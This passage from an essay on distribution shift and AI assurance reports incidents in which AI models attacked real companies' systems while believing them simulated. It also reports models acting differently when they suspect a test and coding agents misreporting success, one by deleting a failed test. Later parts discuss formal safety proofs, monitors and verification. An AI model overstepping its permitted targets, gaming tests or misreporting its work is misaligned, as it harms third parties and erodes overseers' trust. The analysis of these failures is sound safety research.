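Only the first two systems wrote that the internet was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real company, but treated anything it could reach from the exercise as part of the exercise. This closed-world assumption would have been true if the testers had cut off the internet as they intended. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work.

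Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic later showed each result from the session, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly concluded that the system was real after only 1 percent of its actions. When security companies' scanners installed its package, for example, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. The research system did better, since it ran tests to check whether the internet was real. But it counted only 31 percent of the evidence from those tests as signs that it was real, compared with 66 percent for a fresh copy.

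Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. In an experiment that supports the later view, researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 session with extra signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, as before. It stopped uploading the package to the real repository only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

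In another rerun, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when they asked why it was going ahead. Even 5 percent was too high to justify the attack. If solving the exercise is worth B and attacking a real company does harm H, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

0.95B > 0.05H, or equivalently H < 19B

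An exercise is worth very little, and the harm from breaking into a company's database is surely more than 19 times as great.

Anthropic suggests that training may have encouraged the mistake, because most training environments are simulations. This would be a form of label shift. Suppose one training situation in 1,000 is real, and a clue is 100 times as common in real situations as in simulated ones. Seeing the clue raises the chance that a situation is real to only about 9 percent. If half the situations are real, the same clue raises it to 99 percent. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because the fresh copies had the same training and usually read the evidence correctly. What Mythos 5 had already done in the session also mattered. A reminder to attack only the named machines stopped it 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only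 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

### When the system represents the shift

A system has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that such a system might appear safer or less capable in a test than it is.

When an AI system can tell a test from real use, a new kind of distribution shift becomes possible. Unlike a missile detector trained on nights without a moonrise, a language system can represent this difference and choose its actions accordingly. The test may then be misleading even if the task, files and instructions are the same as in real use.

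To see how misleading, let a be the share of test cases that the system takes for tests, and b the share of cases in real use that it takes for tests. Let T be how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and R how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

misbehaviour in tests = aT + (1 − a)R

misbehaviour in use = bT + (1 − b)R

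Subtracting the first line from the second gives

difference = (a − b)(R − T)

If the system can tell tests from real use at all, a is larger than b, and the difference is zero only if R = T, meaning that the system's behaviour does not depend on which setting it thinks it is in. Suppose it judges 90 percent of tests and 10 percent of real cases to be tests, and misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it does not. It will then misbehave in 1.9 percent of tests and 9.1 percent of real cases. Running more tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 1.9 percent.

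Developers could correct the figure with importance weighting if they knew which test cases the system had classified as real use. They would give each of those cases a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. But a system's written reasoning does not always show how it classified a case, so developers cannot sort the cases reliably by reading it.

### How often systems suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. The system considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If all of those cases count as suspicious, 1,000 test runs would include only 40 in which the system did not suspect a test. Even if it behaved well in all 40, it could still misbehave up to 7 percent of the time when it does not suspect a test, at 95 percent confidence.

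But a system can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 tried to measure something closer to whether awareness affected behavior. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator examined the system's internal workings in each audited conversation, and a judge then scored the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the system made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier Claude systems.

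cheema writes that Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the safety of its systems, but gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the system behave better or worse. So in the formula, a is probably high but R − T is unknown.

Systems other than Claude can also tell a test from real use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found this ability in several Chinese systems, including Kimi K2.6, which scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure. These percentages come from different tests with different definitions, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

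### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The best way to measure the effect is to change what a system is told about the setting while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a programming task designed to tempt systems to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

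This is direct evidence that the newer system behaves differently when it is told about a test. However, it comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have treated some runs without the extra line as tests, in which case the true effect is larger.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They studied six systems at OpenAI on long tasks in which the system encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a system that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test improved its results if that information was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

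The two results conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added revealed the test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. Fable 5.2 may have stopped cheating because it learned the purpose of the test, rather than just that it was being tested. If so, the formula needs more than two categories. A system that thinks testers are checking its persistence may push past a restriction that it would respect if it thought they were checking its caution.

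Anthropic's attempt to recreate the break-ins also shows that suspecting a situation is fake can make an AI system behave worse. The researchers simulated the exercise but put the only solution outside the permitted machines. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run they reviewed, the system had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

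Here T seems to be much larger than R, so the rate of harm in use depends mainly on b, how often the system mistakes a real situation for a test. The researchers could not measure b in their simulation, because a system that called the situation fake was correct. The original Mythos 5 incident shows that b is not zero, but one incident is not enough to estimate it.

### More realistic tests and evidence from real use

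Tests can fail to predict an AI system's behaviour even when the system does not recognise them as tests. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic noted some reckless actions. Its audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved using only the permitted machines. Mythos 5 could have failed in that situation even if it had never suspected a test. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

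One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from use, which brings a and b closer together. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, takes conversations with an earlier system, removes identifying details, and has the new system respond. The requests are realistic because real users wrote them, but they do not include anything that people will ask only once the new system is available. Work that involves other computers is also harder to replay, because their recorded responses cannot react to what the new system does, just as recorded drivers cannot react to a new self-driving car.

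Making a test completely realistic can be dangerous. In a cybersecurity test, AISI gave AI systems internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Those restrictions are sensible, but they may make a test easier for an AI system to recognise.

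Another remedy is to train a system to behave the same way in both settings, so that R = T. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Anthropic also trains systems on impossible tasks in which only stopping earns a reward. A version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released version averaged 4.1. Anthropic left the extra training out partly because its staff found the released version more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. The scores come from simulated tests, so they don't show how far the improvement carries over to real use, which is also true of other alignment training.

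Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI systems wrote software, and found that the systems seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent. In one session, a system deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The study is good evidence about a fairly common fault in ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Even if no disaster had occurred in 8,600 independent sessions, the true rate could be as high as one in 2,900, by the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for self-driving cars.

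People also have to find the relevant records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test sessions and missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it overlooked some sessions that had internet access. A wider search of 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as serious. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that look for bad behaviour. The combination is more reliable than any one of them alone, but monitoring real use can reveal a new kind of failure only after it has begun.

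## Proofs of AI safety that rely on an explicit world model

An AI system that can tell a test from real use may pass every test and still misbehave afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give this as one reason why testing alone cannot justify trust in powerful systems. They want developers of such systems to provide a mathematical guarantee of safety, which has three parts:

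- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states in terms of that model which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check

The proof may cover the AI system itself or only one of its outputs, such as a flight plan. If it covers only the plan, nobody has to understand how the system produced it. In Jackson's scheme, the world model belongs in W and the safety specification in R.

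### A drone that brakes in time

Suppose a delivery drone flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The safety specification is that the drone never touches a person while it is moving. In the world model, the drone has the correct location of everyone nearby, and nobody moves faster than 13 metres per second, slightly faster than any sprinter has run.

To stop from speed v with braking a, the drone needs v/a seconds and travels v²/2a metres. In that time, a person running towards it at speed u covers uv/a metres. The drone therefore has to start braking when the nearest person is at a distance of

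D = v²/2a + uv/a = 10 + 26 = 36 metres

A verifier can check this with a barrier function, a quantity that must rise above zero before anything bad can happen. Here the quantity is D − d, where d is the distance to the nearest person. While the drone brakes, D shrinks by v + u metres per second. The distance d cannot shrink faster than that, because v + u is the speed at which the drone and the person approach each other head-on. So if D − d is zero or less when braking starts, it stays zero or less. In this model, the drone cannot hit anyone while it is moving, because d would then be zero while D was still positive, which would make D − d positive.

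People in the model may run in any direction at any speed up to the limit, and the proof covers every case, so it doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called nondeterminism, for modelling people, because nobody has an accurate theory of human behaviour that others could inspect.

The proof is valid, but the drone could still hit a cyclist coming downhill at 20 metres per second, or a person its camera did not detect. The specification also allows someone to run into the spinning rotors of a drone that has stopped in the air, a mistake like the one in Smith's factoring program.

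### How the proposal answers the 1985 argument

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof holds only relative to a model, and they include this condition in their definition of a guarantee. But the definition also requires the world model to cover every possible effect that matters to the specification, and no proof can establish that a world model does so. In reply to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), the mathematician Jobst Heitzig wrote that people can prove things only about a formal model, so it was unclear what the "guarantee" guaranteed.

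One answer is to include the model's own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, whatever happened before. If a proof covers n steps, the system will then meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. The guarantee for an hour's flight is only 96.5 percent if ε is one in a million, and 99.996 percent if ε is one in a billion.

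The formula shows how reliable a model has to be, but someone still has to estimate ε from evidence about the world. If the Thule engineers had estimated it from the errors they knew about, they would have left out the moon, and their probability would have been as misleading as Garwin's.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part of a guarantee instead of treating every proof as equally strong:

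| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
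| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider only the top three levels of verifier strong enough. A high level for one part does not make up for a low level in another. For example, the drone's proof is short enough for anyone to check, but its specification covers only one kind of accident. The highest level for world models also has a drawback. It uses no model, so people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not how those outputs affect people.

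Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Explicit assumptions are an advantage because engineers can check them, for example by measuring the drone's braking and looking up how fast people run. But the model makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and people usually don't write down the assumption that nothing outside the model affects safety.

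They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because a system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can turn into a model people can check.

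### The dispute over world models

In a 2024 critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which anyone could derive a guarantee. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models are based on those laws.

This disagreement hardly matters for the drone. The proof uses the drone's braking rate and an upper limit on how fast a person can run, and both come from measurement. Even with a complete theory of particles, the drone could not work out whether somebody was standing behind a door.

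Dickson's objection is stronger in biology. In 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed requiring proof that the products of DNA-making machines are safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a narrower goal, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, because a program can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list, so calling it safe would mean assuming that the list is complete, which is a closed-world assumption.

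Nora Ammann, another co-author, suggested a compromise in a 2025 reply to critics. To prove that a virus cannot infect people, scientists would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would work only if scientists could reliably predict how the proteins interact.

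Dickson's other main objection is that even with complete rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the current state of the world. Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a proof may need only the claim that "the temperature will stay below 50 degrees". Such a bound works for the speed of the people near the drone, but not for their positions, because the model would leave out anyone the camera missed.

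Engineers could reduce the problem by adding a second sensor. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million. But their failures may not be independent, because a wall may hide a person from both.

Alternatively, the model could treat every hidden place as though somebody might run out of it. The proof would then be much more trustworthy, but the drone would be much less useful. To pass a doorway five metres away, it would have to fly slowly enough to make D no more than five metres:

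v²/10 + 13v/5 ≤ 5

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walking pace.

Omohundro's best reply is that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems whose safety is easy to prove. For example, a company could fly its drones only in a warehouse whose doors stay locked during flights. It would be changing the world to fit the model rather than improving the model. This works well in a warehouse, but a delivery company cannot keep everyone off a street.

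Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since developers still have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the hard part is showing that the model matches reality. The drone's proof takes a few lines of school algebra, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the camera detects people. But the proof did produce a useful requirement that engineers can test, which is that the camera must work at 36 metres. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

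Some of the disagreement is about what supporters are claiming. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that a sufficiently intelligent AI still cannot do what is provably impossible. Ammann claims less in her reply, writing that the approach doesn't promise complete safety or try to give AI systems good goals. She thinks it suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not chatbots, because nobody can specify harm precisely for open-ended conversation. The approach is also less suitable where the outcome depends on what an individual person does. For example, it may be possible to prove that a drone will not strike anyone by treating people as objects with a maximum speed, but proving that it will never frighten anyone would require a model of their minds.

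### What people can prove about neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and would verify the model's outputs instead of the model. But the drone probably uses a neural network to detect people in its camera images, so the proof about braking depends on that network too.

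The usual kind of proof about a network is that its answer stays the same for every input in a stated region. Take a tiny network that receives the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

A ReLU changes negative values to zero, and the network answers "person" if the score is above zero. Suppose the pixels measure 0.8 and 0.2, and each may be off by 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.6. The score is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the network answers "person" for every possible pair of values, including the many that testing could never cover.

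This method is safe but pessimistic, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although the two cannot occur together. The true minimum is 0.4. If each pixel may be off by 0.15, the method gives a lower limit of −0.1 and proves nothing, even though the score never falls below 0.2. In a large network, this pessimism can build up from layer to layer until the limits are useless. Exact methods avoid it by treating each ReLU's zero and nonzero outputs as separate cases, but 300 ReLUs could require 2³⁰⁰ cases.

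In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to skip most of those cases. They proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, which engineers had developed for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. For larger networks, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues introduced a statistical method in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. If enough copies agree, there is a very high probability that no sufficiently small change to the image would alter the result.

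On ImageNet, the method classified 49 percent of the test images correctly with a guarantee that the answer would stay correct under any total change of at most 0.5. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in an image moves each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Turning a camera slightly usually changes the image far more than that.

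A network can satisfy these guarantees and still be wrong, because they only concern whether its answer changes. For example, if the network mistakes a person in a green coat for a bush, someone might prove that it will keep making that mistake regardless of camera noise.

The region is also a model of the world, because it describes how developers expect inputs to vary. "Each pixel may be off by 0.1" describes electrical noise reasonably well but describes fog poorly, because fog changes many pixels by much more and in a related way. Enlarging the region to let every pixel change as much as it does in fog would not solve this, because the region would then include pictures in which nobody could recognise a person, and no useful proof would be possible.

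Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed in 2020 that developers learn the region from data. They train a second network, a generator g, on pairs of images that show the same thing under different conditions. Given an image x and a short list of numbers z, the generator produces a variation of x, such as the same scene in different light. The region is then

all images g(x, z) where the size of z is at most r

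Haoze Wu and colleagues used a similar idea in 2022 to verify neural networks against changes that a generator had learned. The set of images a generator can produce can describe fog or evening light much better than a limit on how much each pixel can change. But if the generator learned from pictures of light fog, the proof may not cover thick fog. Any other learned simulator has the same weakness.

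A proof may also fail because it models the computer inaccurately. Verification tools often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had ruled this out.

### Checking the assumptions during use

A run-time monitor is a program that checks whether the assumptions behind a system's proof still hold while the system is operating. The drone could compare its actual braking with the 5 metres per second squared in the model. If a strong wind behind it halves the braking, D doubles to 72 metres, so a drone that kept using the old figure would brake much too late. A monitor that detects the difference can make the drone slow down or land.

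Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar design for a self-driving car. The car has to meet a full specification in the conditions its designers modelled. If a monitor detects other conditions, a backup system takes over. The backup has to meet only a smaller set of essential rules, under weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

Ammann describes a design that also makes the proof easier. An advanced controller, which may be a learned system that nobody can verify, flies the drone. At each step, a monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still bring the drone to a safe stop if the advanced one continued a little longer. If not, the backup takes over at once. Engineers then have to verify only the backup and the rule for switching to it. The drone's braking proof already has this form, because it holds no matter who or what flies the drone before it starts to brake.

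Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but if it depends on the braking being strong enough, measuring the braking is a sensible way to check whether the guarantee still applies.

A monitor can check only what it can measure, though. If the drone's camera misses a person, its readings look the same as those from an empty street, so no alarm goes off. A self-driving car's monitor would have to recognise a closed freeway lane before it could switch to the backup, and Waymo's cars failed to recognise such closures. Detecting a mismatch also helps only if the backup has time to act. A drone that detects its weak brakes when somebody is 36 metres away may already be too close.

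### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as managing energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

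ARIA has since changed much of the plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI because Dalrymple expected ordinary AI systems to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work went into tools for writing and checking models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

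The programme has moved away from physical systems as well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on software that controls physical processes and turned mainly to cybersecurity, citing the rapid progress of AI. The change makes the modelling easier, because engineers can describe the messages that reach a program much more completely than they can describe the people who might walk under a drone.

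Verified security software has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. People did most of the proof work by hand, and ARIA hopes AI agents can make such work fast and cheap enough for much larger systems.

Safeguarded AI's own demonstrations were still goals in the May 2026 plan. Dalrymple's leading candidate in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that would build security-critical software, with a deadline of October 31, 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists continuing theoretical work, including a project on certificates that extend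 barrier functions to systems with random behaviour. One team from the earlier physical projects has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools, but the interviews and models do not yet show that a guarantee holds in a working supply chain.

A verified firewall would be a valuable demonstration, but it would not test the proposal's hardest claim, that people can model the physical and social world well enough. Its proof would still rely on assumptions about hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the machines running them. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof about the software would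 normally assume that stored bits stay as they are.

Ammann expects AI to do more of the proving, which would leave people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore includes building tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification permits something they do not want, such as a hovering drone with its rotors still spinning.

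## Whether distribution shift is the same problem as the one described in 1985

A proof about a delivery drone depends on assumptions that somebody has to find and check. So does the test score of the network that looks for people in the drone's camera images. This similarity is the main reason to think that distribution shift is the problem Smith described, and the case for that view is a short argument:

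1. People gain assurance about a system by checking it against a stand-in for the world.
2. The stand-in leaves things out.
3. The check cannot show whether the things left out matter.
4. The system acts in the world itself.

To extend the assurance to the world, somebody therefore also has to show that the stand-in is close enough to the world in the ways that matter.

A stand-in is whatever a check uses in place of the world. A proof uses a model, a test uses recorded cases, and a simulated trial uses a simulator.

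### Checking the premises

Almost every check uses a stand-in. Ladkin's exception for proofs was arithmetic, where a specification can describe numbers directly. Tests have similar exceptions. If a museum wants a learned system to label the million photographs in its archive, it can test the system on 10,000 of them chosen at random. Because the test cases come from the same archive the system will label, the margin of 1.4 percentage points holds for the whole archive without any assumption about the future. A program that only ever plays a computer game is another exception, because the simulator is the world it operates in.

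Proofs, tests and simulators all leave things out, in different ways. A proof's model omits whatever its designers did not write down. A test set omits cases that never came up and features that nobody recorded, such as the local economy in the income data. It also contains things that nobody chose to include, such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. A simulator omits whatever its builders or its training data omitted.

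The third premise is true of proofs, because further proofs from the same model will not reveal that it omits the moon. It is true of tests only when developers split one collection into training and test data. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that building a task this way can guarantee the i.i.d. assumption, and then the score cannot reveal that other data differ. If developers test on X-rays from Indiana instead, the same method can show that the first score was misleading, which is not possible with proofs. The new score is direct evidence only about Indiana, though, so the problem comes up again at the next hospital. Engineers can check a simulator too, but only by comparing it with real flights or a test track.

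Nobody disputes that these systems act in the world, so the argument is sound for most proofs, tests and simulations. But it also applies to drug trials and bridges, so it cannot show that Smith's problem and distribution shift are especially close. A drug trial uses a few thousand patients to represent everyone who will later take the drug, and Barwise made much the same point about all applied mathematics.

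### Each problem without the other

Smith's argument has no counterpart to a shift that changes only how often each kind of input occurs. If a program has been proven to sort every list correctly, a change in the mix of lists cannot cause errors. A learned system has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of importance weighting, the error more than tripled when type B inputs became more common, although only the proportions in the training data were wrong.

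Distribution shift requires two settings that differ, but Smith's problem requires only a description that omits something relevant, so it can arise even when nothing shifts. The factoring program returned 1 and 14 from its first day. When engineers installed the traffic detectors, bicycles contained too little metal for them to detect, and still do.

The two problems overlap when a system in use encounters something that was missing from its designers' model or its training data. A moonrise would cause a false alarm whether it was missing from the designers' list or from the training recordings.

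### Descriptions and samples

Even there, a description and a sample have different strengths. A description contains only what its writers thought of, while a sample can include things they missed. A month of recorded echoes at Thule would have included the moon. But a good description can also cover conditions that are missing from the sample. The drone's braking formula gives the right distance at speeds nobody has tried, as long as the brakes work as described. Schölkopf and colleagues write that physical and causal models can predict what happens after conditions change, whereas purely statistical ones are reliable only while conditions stay the same. A computer can learn a statistical model from data, but an intelligent person usually has to come up with a physical one.

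An omission is also easier to look for in a written description than in a dataset or a trained network. A list of things that return radar echoes would fit on a page, and a reader who thinks of the moon can see that it is missing. Nobody can read 158,323 X-rays that way, or the millions of numbers in a network trained on them. But this difference is smaller than it looks, because the Thule designers could read their own description and still missed the moon, while counting the diagnoses at each hospital was enough to show the danger in the X-rays.

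Proofs and tests also differ when an assumption is slightly wrong. If one assumption in W is false, the theorem no longer applies to the real system, even if the system works well. A test score becomes less accurate gradually, because a small share of new cases can add only a small share of errors, though this hardly helps with automatic launch. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal also allows a proof to come with a probability of failure, so the difference is partly a matter of custom.

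Developers can retrain a learned system on its failures, just as programmers can correct an ordinary program after it fails. Thompson's objection that nobody could correct an automatic launch system this way applies to learned systems as well. The main difference is that retraining requires less understanding of the failure. RCA's engineers had to know that the echoes came from the moon before they could design a test to reject them. A hospital in Indiana could add its own X-rays to the training data without knowing why the system did badly on them, although it would have little idea whether the repair would work in Ohio.

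A much bigger difference is that a learned system often gets a case right even when nobody prepared for it. Thompson's billing program could only apply its rule, so it sent out a bill for £0.00.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained more than 3,000 systems, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar data and on shifted data. The shifts included rebuilt test sets, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

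For most of the shifts, systems that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the shifted data, and the relationship was very regular. R² measures this regularity as the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. It was at least 0.94 for nearly all the shifts where Miller and colleagues report a clear trend. The exception was the wildlife photographs, where R² was 0.88 for systems pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for the rest.

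The lines are straight only on a stretched scale, on which going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations above average that a value must be to exceed a share p of a bell curve. For example, z(95%) is about 1.64. In a simple theoretical case, where each of two labels corresponds to a cloud of points, the researchers proved that approximately

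z(accuracy after the shift) = (α/γ) × z(accuracy before)

The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, accuracy falls from 80 percent to 72, from 95 to 87.5, and from 99 to about 95, so the systems keep the same ranking and the more accurate ones lose fewer points.

The proof also assumes that the shift moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the direction a classifier uses to separate the labels. The relationship can fail if an opponent who knows the classifier chooses the direction. It therefore depends on the shift having little to do with what the classifier relies on.

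That condition sometimes fails, as it did when the pneumonia system relied on recognising the hospital. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend when systems had to spot tumours in tissue from a new hospital. Among systems that were 95 percent accurate on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent. This is an example of D'Amour's underspecification. In the income data, accuracy in California was also a poor guide to accuracy in Puerto Rico.

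Where the trend holds, learned systems differ from the programs Smith had in mind. Making an image classifier more accurate on ordinary photographs usually makes it more accurate on unusual ones too, whereas proving more about the Thule program would not have helped it handle the moon. But the old data isn't enough to work out the slope of the line, which requires first testing several systems on labeled examples from the new setting.

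### CLIP and the dispute over what was new

Training on more varied data can make a system more accurate under distribution shift than is usual for systems with the same accuracy on ordinary test data. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP lost much less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on drawings and other unusual pictures. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) credits CLIP with showing that a classifier with enough training data can withstand shift about as well as people do.

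Researchers disagreed about what caused the improvement. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes it almost entirely to the variety of the training images. On this view, captions helped only indirectly, by letting developers use varied images without first sorting them into categories. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* questions whether captions matter so little, since the systems that people compare usually differ in several ways at once.

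The comparison with 1985 depends more on whether the unusual pictures were new to CLIP. A drawing of a dog is new to a classifier trained only on photographs, but the internet contains many drawings. If CLIP had trained on many of them, its developers had restored the overlap between training and test data, much as the Thule engineers could have added the moon to their list. CLIP's performance would then be poor evidence that a system can cope with something absent from its training.

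*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) cites an experiment in which CLIP kept most of its advantage after researchers removed the training images most similar to the test images, so it had not just memorised near copies. But in 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP systems without drawings, paintings and similar pictures, and found that a significant part of CLIP's usual accuracy on such pictures had come from training on that style. The two results are compatible because CLIP can recognise a drawing unlike any particular drawing it trained on, but does much better if it trained on drawings of some kind.

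### Games without instructions

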